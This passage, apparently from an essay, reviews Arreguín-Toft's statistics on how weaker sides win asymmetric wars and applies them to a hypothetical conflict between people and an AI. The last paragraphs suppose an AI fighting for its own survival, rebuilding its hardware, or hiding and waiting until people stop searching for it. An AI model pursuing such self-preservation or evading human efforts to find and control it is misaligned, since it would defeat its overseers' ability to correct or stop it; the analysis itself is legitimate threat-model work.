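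He measured power by multiplying a side's population by the size of its armed forces. He halved the result for the stronger side, because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere, and then required a ratio of at least five to one. A country with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its opponent would just qualify, since 3.2² is about 10 and half of that is 5. The gap was therefore often smaller than "five to one" suggests, and far smaller than some of the gaps that a catastrophe might create.

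Arreguín-Toft argues that the combination of strategies matters more than power. Direct strategies aim to destroy the enemy's armed forces or stop them from taking territory. Indirect strategies aim at the enemy's will to fight, through guerrilla warfare or deliberate violence against civilians. Adrien Schu's review of the book, *How the Weak Win Wars* (French Ministry of Defence, 2013), describes this argument.

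| Strategies of the two sides | Wars | Stronger side won | Weaker side won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both direct or both indirect | 151 | 76.8% | 23.2% |
| One direct, one indirect | 22 | 36.4% | 63.6% |

The difference is large, but the lower row contains only 22 wars, of which the weaker side won 14. If those wars were a random sample, the weaker side's true chance of winning could be from about 43 to 80 per cent. The two sides also chose their strategies, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of countries that chose guerrilla warfare or where they fought.

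Schu raises other problems. By Arreguín-Toft's own account, the communist side in Vietnam was losing militarily by 1969, yet it won because it delayed defeat until the United States gave up. Soviet troops in Afghanistan eventually adopted an indirect approach like the guerrillas' and did them serious damage, but the Soviet Union still withdrew without winning. Both cases suggest that the will to continue mattered more than how the two sides' strategies matched up. Weaker sides also won more often when both sides used the same approach, from 7 per cent of such wars in 1800–1849 to 32 per cent in 1950–2003, so something other than strategy must explain part of the trend.

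These figures are hard to apply to an AI. The political scientist Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that a strong country often loses because it has less at stake. The weaker side is fighting to survive, while the strong country's citizens get tired of the deaths and the cost, and its army can go home. An AI might have no citizens to answer to and nowhere to withdraw to, and it could replace the robots it lost. If it was fighting for its own survival, it might never give up. It might also decide that fighting people in remote mountains was not worth the effort. Those people would then survive, but without regaining control of anything else.

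Time might not help people either. The Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences notes that wars last longer when one side uses a direct strategy and the other an indirect one, and that the weaker side gains leverage the longer it survives. This works against a government whose costs keep rising. Against an AI, the same guerrilla strategy could be sensible or hopeless, depending on the disaster. An AI that could build its own power stations and chips would grow stronger while people hid, whereas one that had lost its supply of chips would grow weaker.

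After a disaster that cut the machines off, the AI would be the weaker side, and the historical statistics would count in its favour. It could avoid open fighting and wait for people to lose interest in searching for it. Arreguín-Toft excluded the few wars in which a very unequal balance of forces evened out considerably during the fighting. A mid-conflict catastrophe, or an AI that kept growing, could cause that kind of change.
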